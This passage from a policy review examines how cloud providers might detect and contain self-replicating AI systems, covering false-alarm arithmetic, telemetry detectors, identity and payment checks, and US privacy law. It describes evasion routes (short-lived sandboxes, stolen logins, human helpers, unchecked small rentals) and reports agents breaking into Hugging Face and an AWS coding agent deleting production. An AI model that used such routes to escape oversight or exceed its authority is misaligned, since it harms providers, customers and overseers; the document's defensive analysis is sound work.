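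Providers can search for exposed logins and cancel them before anyone uses them. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face could in principle have found and cancelled them first by searching its public datasets for its own login format. This would be easier than looking for a replica, because a provider knows exactly what its logins look like but can only guess what a replica looks like. It would not help against logins that criminals take from private machines, or against a system that rents machines through its own account.

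### Agents that move between short-lived machines

Hugging Face reported that the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes. A host that saw one sandbox would have seen only a small part of the activity, and the sandbox might have been gone before anyone looked at it. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions. If these came evenly from the 700 agents that joined the attack, each agent took only about 25.

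Siddik concludes that nobody has established which detection method would find a useful share of agents that move between short-lived machines, or how many false alarms it would cause. This is the least researched of the five kinds of weakness he examines. The evidence is mainly Hugging Face's account and proposals for how such agents might be built, and there are no independent measurements of whether a defender could detect them. He warns against reading the thousands of actions that Hugging Face recorded as a detection rate, because they measure how busy the agents were.

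Siddik worked alone on the review and did not attempt an exhaustive search, and only 12 of his 99 sources were peer-reviewed. He could have missed a relevant test, especially one that a security company had not published. He also relied on the companies' early statements about the incidents. OpenAI's later report is much more detailed, but it doesn't provide such a test either, because it describes what a new monitor would have caught in one known case and gives no false alarm rate.

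The problem is probably worse for API-dependent agents than for weight-carrying systems. An API-dependent agent can start work in a new sandbox almost at once and abandon it a few minutes later. A weight-carrying replica takes much longer to set up, as the experiments by Air and colleagues showed. If it moved every few minutes, it would have no time to do anything else, and each move would add another large transfer to the flow records. A small model on a fast network could move more often, so this protection may weaken as small models improve.

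Siddik also leaves open when a provider's measurements could distinguish an agent from a skilled human attacker. Hugging Face was confident within days that an agent system had attacked it, but still didn't know which model was involved. A provider can shut down a hijacked machine without knowing whether an agent or a human is behind the attack, but it would need to know to decide whether to search the rest of its network for replicas. A single compromised machine may not contain enough evidence to tell.

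## How many false alarms would monitoring raise?

A provider that checked every customer for a self-replicating AI system would probably raise far more false alarms than true ones, even with a very accurate test. Replicas are likely to be rare, and a small error rate still produces many false alarms across millions of honest customers. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate here is the share of all accounts that replicas actually use.

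The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows how many replicas a real provider hosts. Suppose a provider has 2 million accounts, and 5 of them belong to a self-replicating system. The provider's test catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average, it raises 4.5 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Only about 0.2% of the alarms are correct, even though the test classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly.

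Before the test, the odds that an account belongs to the system are about 1 to 400,000. A replica is 900 times as likely as an honest customer to set off the alarm (90% ÷ 0.1%), so an alarm raises the odds to 900 to 400,000, or about 1 to 444. For half the alarms to be right, a replica would have to be about 400,000 times as likely as an honest customer to set one off.

A follow-up test can remove most false alarms. Suppose it also catches 90% of replicas and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, and its errors are independent of the original test's. If the provider runs it on the flagged accounts, about 20 false alarms and 4 true ones would remain, so 17% of the alarms would be correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 500 hours to check the original list and six hours to check the remaining alarms.

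The example also assumes that the provider runs each test once. If it ran the original test every day and the errors fell on different customers each time, it would raise 60,000 false alarms in a month. If the errors fell on the same customers each time, staff could check those accounts once and then exempt them, but would miss a system that later took over an exempt account.

### Why a follow-up test may add little

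In practice, signals are rarely independent, because one innocent decision often produces several of them. A company that sets up an open-weight model to work through its archive overnight will download a very large file, start an inference server and keep a chip busy while serving no outside users. A provider that counted these as three independent pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate how suspicious the activity was.

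Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a business whose ordinary work looks like replication. That makes 2,000 accounts, enough to explain every false alarm in the example. The follow-up test may wrongly flag only 1% of customers in general, but it would probably flag a much larger share of these businesses. If it flagged half of them, there would still be 1,000 false alarms and 4 true ones, so only 0.4% of the alarms would be correct.

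A provider can measure this overlap by running both tests on its old records and counting the customers that set off both. It should look for signals with different innocent causes. For example, a company's overnight job can cause both a busy chip and a large download, but not a chain of copies across unrelated customers' accounts.

Another option is a stricter test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* suggests that a regulator would want to catch every case, while a cloud provider would probably accept more misses to avoid flagging legitimate customers. In the example, a test that caught half of the replicas and wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 100,000 would raise about 20 false alarms and 2.5 true ones, so about 11% of its alarms would be correct. That is not much worse than the two independent tests together.

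Missing half of the replicas matters less if finding one leads investigators to the others. If the stricter test missed each replica independently, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. But copies of the same system behave alike, so a test that misses one may well miss all five.

The provider could also check only the accounts that rent chips large enough for a capable model. If 100,000 of the 2 million accounts did so, and all five replicas were among them, the original test would raise 100 false alarms instead of 2,000, and about 4% of its alarms would be right. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the customers who look most like replicas also rent AI chips. The provider would also miss API-dependent agents, which don't need such chips.

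Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six relevant ones, which gives a real base rate, though for break-ins rather than replication. On those runs, the original test in the example would have raised about 141 false alarms and found five or six true cases. The models in those runs had been told to attack computer systems, so the base rate among ordinary cloud customers should be much lower.

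### Legitimate customers that look like replicas

Automatic scaling is the most familiar activity that can be mistaken for self-replication. A provider can use its control-plane logs to estimate how many customers scale automatically. When a customer triggers an alarm, the provider can compare the activity with that customer's usual pattern. This comparison works less well for a new customer or one whose business has just started to grow.

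Software testing also creates many short-lived machines, and security testing involves network scans and deliberate break-ins. Staff can then mistake a real problem for routine testing, as happened when OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

Some customers run very large numbers of agents. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI tests that led to that break-in, so a single company can produce as much automated activity as a sizeable outbreak. Bollinger and colleagues also describe software vendors whose agents may serve hundreds of client companies at once, running in whichever cloud each client uses. Such a product could look to a provider like one program spreading through the accounts of unrelated customers. A family tree of the machines should help providers distinguish it from a self-replicating system.

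An authorised agent can also create machines that nobody expected. Bollinger and colleagues recount a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, decided to delete and rebuild the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An alarm about an agent creating unexpected infrastructure would have been a false alarm for self-replication but still useful to the customer.

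A developer can also deliberately build an agent that earns money and pays for its own server. Its billing records may look like those of any other customer who pays on time, so a provider would have trouble even counting such agents. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees thought agents might make payments using blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and warned that analysts could overestimate how much they can learn about a particular agent from those records.

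An agent isn't self-replicating just because it pays for a server. If the agent also spent its earnings on copies of itself, an alarm would be correct even if the developer intended the copying. The provider would still have to find out whether the copying broke the provider's rules or endangered anyone.

Researchers are a small group of customers, but their work is especially easy to mistake for a real threat. The experiments in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used seven types of cloud chip and included 36 cryptocurrency-mining jobs and 421 disguised training jobs. Air and colleagues ran a working chain of replicas on rented machines in four countries. A detector that found their chain would have identified the software correctly, but a provider that shut it down would have stopped a safety experiment.

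Many other customers simply run models. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that this work, called inference, will account for about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. Those figures measure computing rather than customers, but they suggest that the largest group of customers who could be mistaken for a self-replicating AI is growing quickly.

### How well can telemetry tell workloads apart?

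Researchers report high accuracy at the related task of telling AI training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that measures the power of a whole data centre.

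| Study | Measurement | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work, with 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 chip, with 17 AI models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and other work |
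| Kimpson | Electric current, about 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 chip, using a very small model | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged, with false alarms in 0.6% of periods of text generation and 0.1% of idle periods |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre | Simulated data, with no attempt to hide the training | At least 96% of training runs detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |

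None of these tests is designed to detect replicas, and even a perfect one could rule out only customers who are training models. If two-thirds of the 2,000 false alarms in the invented example came from customers running inference and the rest from customers training models, a perfect test would still leave about 1,300 false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference could grow more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart.

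The share of alarms that are correct in a published test also depends on the base rate. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 97.4% of the training alarms were correct, but 867 of the 1,404 runs (62%) were training. If only 1% had been training, about a quarter of the alarms would have been correct. A replica detector with the same error rates would find all or nearly all of the five replicas among the 2 million accounts in the example, but it would also raise about 61,000 false alarms.

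Results from one kind of chip may not hold for another. The same study found that a classifier developed on readings from several kinds of chip worked very well on a kind that was not among them. But classifiers developed on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on models they had held back during development, which is a fair test of how it handles unfamiliar models, but they used only one chip. Their models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, a range that excludes even the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that spread through Air and colleagues' chain.

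Kimpson and colleagues' simulated detector looks for the regular rise and fall in power that training produces. Other work with a similar rhythm, such as inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, can therefore also cause false alarms. Accuracy can also fall when a tenant knows the test and adapts its work to it.

The same study reduced random errors by combining evidence over time. Its detector classifies five minutes of data at a time, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. When the researchers combined the evidence, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A cloud provider could do the same with repeated checks of one customer, but a self-replicating system might be copying itself while the evidence builds up. Combining checks also doesn't prevent false alarms about a customer whose normal work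 always looks suspicious.

### Should a provider look for anything unusual?

An alternative is anomaly detection, in which the provider learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. This works without examples of real replicas, which are not available to study. But it requires a good description of normal activity, which is hard to produce because cloud customers can run almost anything.

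Kimpson's experiment shows how much depends on that description. When he gave the detector recordings of the declared work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), it raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would still produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too little evidence to establish a reliable rate.

When Kimpson gave the detector only recordings of text generation, it signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. It also flagged every period when the model was reading prompts, which is an ordinary part of inference. He then raised the alarm threshold to allow for idle time, without giving the detector recordings of an idle chip. The false alarms stopped, but the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training that it had caught with the full set of recordings. A provider that knows little about its customers'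 normal work would face the same choice between constant false alarms and missed detections.

The people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed disagreed about anomaly detection. One security engineer thought it had never really succeeded and said that signatures of known threats, written by human analysts, had worked better. An AI safety researcher favoured it as the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before, but accepted that a sufficiently advanced system could blend in.

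A software engineer who builds AI products called trying to tell agents from humans "futile" because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people. The engineer advised treating agents like human actors and applying the same security practices to both. Another objection from the interviews was that two instances may have nothing in common for a signature to match, because agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each deployment.

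These views conflict less than they seem to, partly because the interviewees were answering different questions. The security engineer and the software engineer were among four people interviewed about traces in computer infrastructure, and the safety researcher was among three interviewed about behaviour. The paper calls the preference for anomaly detection a consensus, but it attributes the argument to only one of those three. With so few interviews, the number of people on each side is very weak evidence for either view.

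The security engineer's experience is the best guide to ordinary cloud accounts, where the provider doesn't know what is normal. Kimpson's results suggest that anomaly detection could work better on machines with a narrow, declared purpose. Heim and colleagues propose asking customers what they intend to run and following up when a classifier's result is uncertain. If a customer declared that a server was for one chatbot, the provider could check the server's activity against that declaration, but many customers would find it a nuisance to update the declaration whenever their work changed.

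Signatures would raise the fewest false alarms when they match a developer's private weights, but they are much weaker for open-weight models. The objection about custom infrastructure also applies to open-weight models, since Air and colleagues' agents set up their copies differently from run to run.

The software engineer may be too pessimistic about telling agents from people, since a rented AI server that runs a model all day looks quite different from a person using a laptop. But most agents on rented machines are there legitimately, so a provider that identifies an agent still knows little about whether it is a replica. Judging behavior instead avoids that problem. This would work well against a system that breaks into other customers' machines, but less well against one that rents its machines and pays its bills, because each of its actions is something customers are allowed to do.

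There is little data to settle the argument. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack. A provider could already measure false alarms by running a proposed test on its existing customers, since nearly all of them are honest. It could also run known replicas in its own isolated accounts to find out how many the test would catch. Kimpson did a similar check with known training jobs. His working detector flagged all of that activity, and the one that had largely stopped raising alarms flagged 0.17% of it.

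## Could identity and payment checks stop such a system from renting machines?

An identity check could stop a self-replicating AI system from opening a cloud account under an invented name, without the provider having to guess from chip readings what the customer is doing. But the most detailed proposal for such checks focuses on customers who rent thousands of chips, while a replica may need only two. A check at sign-up also doesn't help if the system uses an account or a machine that someone else already has.

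### What a know-your-customer check verifies

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. To fight money laundering, US law requires banks to identify their customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out AI chips.

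Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a company might have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors. The people who control it would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would compare these details with official registries and ask roughly what the customer wanted the chips for. Egan and Heim expect the identity details to be easy to obtain, because companies already give them to their banks, but they accept that the stated purpose is much harder to confirm without looking at the customer's work.

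An AI system has no passport and isn't a legal person. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks computing power to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. To pass this check, the system would need a forged or stolen identity, or the help of a real person. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn that agents might generate fake identity documents or steal real ones. The models AISI tested already did well at obtaining money and computing power.

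If a provider checks a customer only at sign-up and then lets the account grow freely, a system that gets through once can make all its copies in the same account. The provider could instead limit a new account to a few chips and repeat the check before raising the limit. Each repeat check would give the provider another chance to turn the system away, but it would also delay honest customers whose business is growing.

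### Would one server reach the threshold?

Egan and Heim's full check applies only to customers whose chips perform more than a threshold number of calculations in total. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. In a later comment to the US Commerce Department, they supported a threshold of 10^26 calculations, the number in an October 2023 US executive order.

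An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so

time to reach the threshold in seconds = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15).

Two H100s, enough to run the largest Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests, would take about 1,600 years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. A standard eight-chip server would take about 400 years. To reach it within one year, a customer would need about 3,200 chips running at full speed, which is 1,600 two-chip replicas in a single account. Even those replicas would probably not trigger the check, because they would be running inference and Egan and Heim designed the threshold for training.

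They set the threshold high on purpose. They think monitoring the computing behind every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. To show how large such a burden can get, they cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which makes the few large developers easy to pick out. A replica would be among the many small customers below the threshold.

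US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting theirs into several smaller ones. Egan and Heim worry that AI developers would divide a training run between providers in the same way. They suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a technique that reveals which entries two lists share and keeps the rest secret. This could expose a company with accounts at several providers, but it would expose a self-replicating system only if the system used the same identity more than once.

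For customers below the threshold, Heim and Egan also propose in their comment that providers tell the government every six months how much AI computing customers in each region have rented. A single replica would be too small to notice in such a total. A very large outbreak might be visible, but perhaps half a year late.

A replica would be more likely to come under the light checks in the 2023 proposal. Egan and Heim suggested these for all cloud customers, with thorough checks only above the threshold. They thought the government could base the light checks on a January 2021 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify who opens accounts.

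### The US proposal to check foreign customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require US cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers, however little computing they rent. Before opening an account, a provider would have to obtain the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address, and verify the customer's identity using documents or other evidence. The rule would also apply to free trials, so it would probably cover some of the free hosting plans that could support an API-dependent agent.

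A foreign customer renting one server for a replica would therefore have to pass the check. If a customer claimed to be American, the provider would need only "reasonable due diligence" to confirm this, and the rule's other identity requirements would then no longer apply. The rule was written to help investigators trace foreign hackers, and it offers little protection against a system that uses a real American's identity.

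If the provider couldn't establish who a foreign customer was, it could refuse to open an account, close an existing one, or allow limited use under closer monitoring. It would keep the identity records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Each year, it would tell the department how many foreign customers it had failed to verify.

A provider could be exempted from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme against abuse. The programme would have to look for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. The department would also consider whether the provider had joined a consortium that shares data about abuse. Against a self-replicating system, such a programme might be more useful than the identity checks, because it continues after sign-up and can cover American customers too. Its usefulness would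 depend largely on which red flags each provider chose. The rule's examples are general signs of fraud and hacking, and none is specific to self-replicating software.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal implements the 2021 order and part of the 2023 order on AI, and the department accepted comments until 29 April 2024. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. Checking every foreign sign-up could burden them more than it would Microsoft or Amazon. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which he had issued himself. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025.

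Congress has since taken up a related problem, Chinese customers' use of American AI chips through the cloud. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have operated on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote access where use of the technology could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill on 30 July as still moving through Congress. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank,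 argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

The bill could indirectly encourage identity checks, since a provider that needs a licence to serve certain customers has to find out who its customers are. But the controls would depend on the customer and the risk to national security, so they would probably not cover a replica that rented machines in the name of an ordinary American company, whatever the software did.

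### What does a new customer have to show now?

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. In practice, scrutiny depends partly on the size of the order. Customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim think the provider may already run something like a know-your-customer (KYC) check to make sure it gets paid. A small customer can sign up online with the details that Heim and colleagues describe, which are easy to falsify.

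It may be possible to rent a lot of computing power without an identity check. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant reported renting three servers the week before, each with eight H100s, "without any KYC". Each server could hold one copy of GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per parameter, and all three would cost $60 to $96 an hour at Air and colleagues' prices. This is a single undated anecdote about an unnamed company, so it is evidence that such rentals have been possible but not that they are common.

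Payment can serve as a weak identity check. Banks have usually identified the people they issue cards to, so a provider that accepts only cards benefits from the bank's check, unless the card is stolen. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name. Recording the wallet's address, as the Commerce Department proposed, would help investigators link payments from the same wallet but wouldn't by itself identify the owner.

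New payment systems could remove the need to sign up for an account. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that buy and sell, describes x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The agent can buy data or computing this way without a person's approval or an existing billing relationship. A provider that rented out whole servers this way would have no account application to check.

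In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found that x402 had early users but wasn't yet standardised. They considered the most mature of these systems to be the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe developed with Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. Several of the others were drafts or proposals with little real use. A provider can also accept automatic payments and still require an account, so automatic payment doesn't necessarily remove identity checks.

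### Checking the agent as well as the customer

A verified customer's agent may do things the customer never approved, like the one in *Personality self-replicators* that rents a server while its user sleeps.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks for financial markets. The checks would also make sense for an agent renting a machine.

| Check | What it establishes | Applied to the sleeping user's agent |
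|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent and is legally responsible for it | The user, so the agent passes |
| Capability | Which tasks the agent can perform | It can rent and set up servers |
| Authority | What the agent may do and how much it may spend | It fails if she never allowed it to rent servers |
| Provenance | Which instruction led to the action | She asked it to copy itself but may not have approved a purchase |
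| Recourse | Who can pause the agent or reverse the action | The user, once she wakes up |

Gong stresses that an agent's ability to do something doesn't mean it has permission. A customer can enforce an agent's permissions by giving it a wallet with a spending limit and a list of approved sellers. A $20 daily limit would prevent the agent from renting two H100s for $120 to $192 a day, but might not prevent it from renting a small server for an API-dependent copy. The limit works only while the agent has no other source of money.

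A provider has to know that a customer is an AI agent before it can check the agent's identity. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers, which could accompany important actions such as requesting a large amount of computing. An identifier could link to an "agent card" that names the people responsible and records whether a user or another agent started the agent. If every copy carried an accurate card, a provider could trace the replicas' lineage from the cards instead of reconstructing it from flow records.

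A self-replicating system has no reason to carry an accurate card. A provider could refuse requests without one, but Chan and colleagues note that an agent can avoid the interfaces meant for software and imitate a human user. Ordinary scripts also order machines routinely, so a missing card would be weak evidence of a self-replicating system until most legitimate software had one. Registries of agents aren't yet reliable enough to solve this problem. Gong cites research on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, which found that many entries were placeholders rather than working agents.

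Chan and colleagues also say cloud providers could help oversee agents that customers run themselves. A provider that identifies a large deployment of agents could ask the operator to prove that it has measures such as identifiers, real-time monitoring or activity logs. A provider could reasonably ask this of a company running thousands of agents, and the answer could help staff resolve a false alarm. But like Egan and Heim's threshold, this check applies to large users of computing and would miss the first few replicas. Chan and colleagues say all of these measures need more research, partly because a few companies control much of the market and would learn a great deal about their customers.

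### Can anyone lock down rented computing?

AI safety researchers have argued online about whether identity and payment checks could keep autonomous AI systems from getting computing power. The optimists think it would be hard to stop such a system from earning money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from spending that money on computing. They also think the system would become easier to find as it grew, because more copies doing more work leave more traces. And if governments agreed to slow AI development, they could presumably also agree to restrict these systems.

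The pessimists reply that a system needs only one seller that doesn't check who its customers are. Large numbers of AI chips and gaming cards are already in private hands around the world, with no central record of who has them. If the US and its allies introduced strict checks, another country might keep its rules loose to attract business. People could also buy or rent hardware for the system, whether or not they knew what it was for. The pessimists compare the problem with insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have rarely eliminated, even with enormous effort.

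The two sides disagree less about scale. In one of the most detailed arguments on the pessimistic side, the world could shut these systems out of most of the chip supply, and their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully, but finding and shutting down every last copy would be very hard. Checks that failed to stop the first replica could still be valuable if they kept a system at dozens of copies instead of thousands.

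How well these checks work also depends on how large a capable model has to be. One participant considered a model with weights of 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, which implies about 10 trillion parameters. It would fill eight servers with eight 80 GB chips each, which would cost roughly $115,000 to $184,000 a month at Air and colleagues' prices. A provider could reasonably ask questions before accepting such an order from an unknown customer. The open-weight models that have replicated in tests are far smaller, so a check on large orders alone would miss them.

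On present evidence, a self-replicating system could find somewhere to run despite identity and payment checks. The replicas in Air and colleagues' study needed one or two chips each, and when Egan and Heim wrote, the US had no general legal duty in effect to check small customers. Checks are more likely to limit the system's growth than to keep it from running at all, provided that most large providers check their customers and limit what each one can rent.

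### Stolen accounts, hijacked servers and human helpers

Even a perfect identity check verifies only the account owner, who may have passed it years before a self-replicating system stole the login. The provider could ask the owner to confirm an unusual order before accepting it. The request should go to a separate device, because an agent that controls the owner's computer may be able to approve requests shown there.

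A system that breaks into running servers, as the agents in Air and colleagues' international chain did, doesn't go through identity or payment checks. Stricter checks could even make break-ins more attractive. Providers that introduce checks would still need to watch for break-ins and unusual transfers.

Willing human helpers are even harder to exclude. Someone who wants to release a self-replicating system can rent the first machine with a real passport and a valid card. Others might rent machines for pay, believing that they work for an ordinary start-up. Egan and Heim discuss a similar problem with shell companies, which exist mainly to hide their owners. They expect that requiring companies to disclose their real owners would help, but that determined people would still hide. A company could formally comply with such a rule by registering a paid helper as its owner.

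The records would still be useful if the provider later found a replica some other way. The provider could look for other accounts with the same owner, address or card, and investigators would have a real person to question. The risk of being questioned may deter some people from helping the system. It would be less of a deterrent to helpers in countries whose authorities don't cooperate, and it wouldn't stop a system that had stolen someone's identity without their knowledge.

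## What would monitoring cost in privacy, and what does the law allow?

How much privacy customers lose depends mostly on how far into their machines a provider has to look. Billing totals, which the provider already has, reveal little, but a customer's files could contain medical records or a rival's unreleased product. US and EU law both leave providers fairly free to keep usage records and investigate a particular suspect. The law is stricter when a provider reads content or gives it to the authorities, and strictest when a government wants every customer searched.

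Nearly all the customers a provider would check are honest, and monitoring would reduce their privacy. A self-replicating AI system isn't a person and has no privacy for the law to protect.

### Which kinds of monitoring are most intrusive?

The table ranks six kinds of monitoring by how much access the provider needs, from least to most.

| Monitoring | What the provider examines | What it could reveal about an innocent customer |
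|---|---|---|
| Billing totals | Hours of chip use and total traffic | A start-up has tripled its computing, perhaps before a launch |
| Telemetry | Chip load, power and memory use over time | When an AI company trains a model, and on how many chips |
| Flow records | Addresses, times and volumes | A newspaper's server received files from a government ministry |
| File matching | Fingerprints of stored files | Which open model a company uses, or whether a journalist has a particular leaked document |
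| Memory scanning | Data that programs are using at that moment | Passwords, or patient records that are encrypted on the disk |
| Reading content | Files, prompts and messages | A full medical history, or a draft article that names its sources |

More access to a machine doesn't always mean staff learn more. If a program compares files with a list and reports only the matches, staff learn nothing about the other files. Staff can collect flow records without access to the machine, but they could search a year of those records for everyone who had sent a file to a particular newspaper.

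The ranking also varies by customer. An AI company may worry most about telemetry, because it can expose a training run. A hospital would lose little privacy if a provider monitored its power use, but a great deal if the provider inspected the memory of its cloud machines.

Deleting flow records after a day would protect customers' privacy better than keeping them for a year. But Anthropic found the break-ins in its own tests months later only because it had kept its records. A provider could instead keep records of only very large transfers, which would preserve much of the evidence of copied weights and leave out most ordinary connections.

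Egan and Heim argue that oversight based on usage totals needs no privacy trade-off, because the provider already has the totals. Such oversight requires no extra data collection, but using the data to report customers to a government is a new purpose, and customers may reasonably object to that. The objection is weak for a yearly total and stronger for a minute-by-minute record.

### What can a US provider inspect and disclose?

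A U.S. Senate report (1986) argued that a business's privacy interest in its records shouldn't change because someone else's computer processes them. It warned that the Constitution might not protect such records at all, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that a customer couldn't contest the disclosure of his bank records. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986.

The U.S. Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose more than what it may look at. The act makes unauthorised access to stored communications a crime, but exempts access that the provider authorises. A cloud provider that opened a customer's stored files would therefore probably not violate that prohibition, though it might well break its contract with the customer.

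In general, a company that offers storage or computing to the public may not disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone else. This protection covers only data that the provider holds solely to store or process, and that it isn't authorised to read for any other service. A customer might lose the protection by accepting terms that let the provider read the data for other services.

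The rule for records, such as names, bills and flow records, is looser. It bars a provider from giving them to a government agency without a legal ground, but not from giving them to another company.

The act makes several exceptions to these bans, and the U.S. Code's *Section 2702* extends the emergency exception to records.

| Ground for disclosure | What the provider may disclose | Would it fit a self-replicating system? |
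|---|---|---|
| The customer consents | Contents and records | Yes, if the customer has clearly agreed |
| The provider must protect its own rights or property | Contents and records | Probably, if the system attacked the provider or used a stolen card, but less clearly if it pays its bills |
| The provider came across apparent evidence of a crime inadvertently | Contents, to law enforcement | Probably not, since a provider that scans for replicas doesn't find one inadvertently |
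| An emergency involves danger of death or serious injury | Contents and records, to a government agency | Only if the system threatened lives, for example by attacking a hospital |

The Wiretap Act covers communications as they cross a network. Its main provision, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes intercepting them a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A provider's staff may still intercept them when that is a "necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The USENIX slide *System Operator Privileges* gives the example of logging every keystroke a suspected intruder types.

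The same provision bans companies that carry voice calls from monitoring them at random, except for quality checks. According to the Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, a 1994 law widened the exception for providers to cover electronic communications. The ban on random monitoring still mentions only wire communication, the legal term for voice calls.

Relying on this to sample customers' traffic would be risky for a cloud provider, because it would still have to show that the sampling was necessary. Reading the traffic of millions of customers to find a few replicas is very different from watching one suspected intruder. Consent is a safer basis, because federal law normally requires only one party's consent, and a customer is usually a party to its own server's traffic.

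Flow records have a clearer legal basis. The Wiretap Act lets a provider record that a communication began or ended, in order to protect itself, another provider or a user from "fraudulent, unlawful or abusive use". This covers break-ins and stolen logins. A replica that rents its machine honestly is a harder case, because the provider would have to argue that its use was abusive. That argument would be stronger if the terms of service forbade self-replicating software.

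The police may also intercept an intruder's communications if the computer's owner or operator agrees, the messages are relevant to a lawful investigation, and the police capture nobody else's traffic. This could help with a hijacked server but not a rented one, because the act's definition of an intruder excludes anyone known to have a contract to use the computer.

Congress wrote most of these rules long before anyone rented out AI chips, and neither act mentions scanning a running machine's memory. A court might also have to decide whether a company that rents out bare servers provides a communication service.

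### When the government asks for the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it binds only the government and its agents, as the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). A provider that scans its machines on its own initiative is a private party. However, Midpage's digest of *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) cites a Supreme Court ruling that government encouragement or participation can make a private searcher the government's agent.

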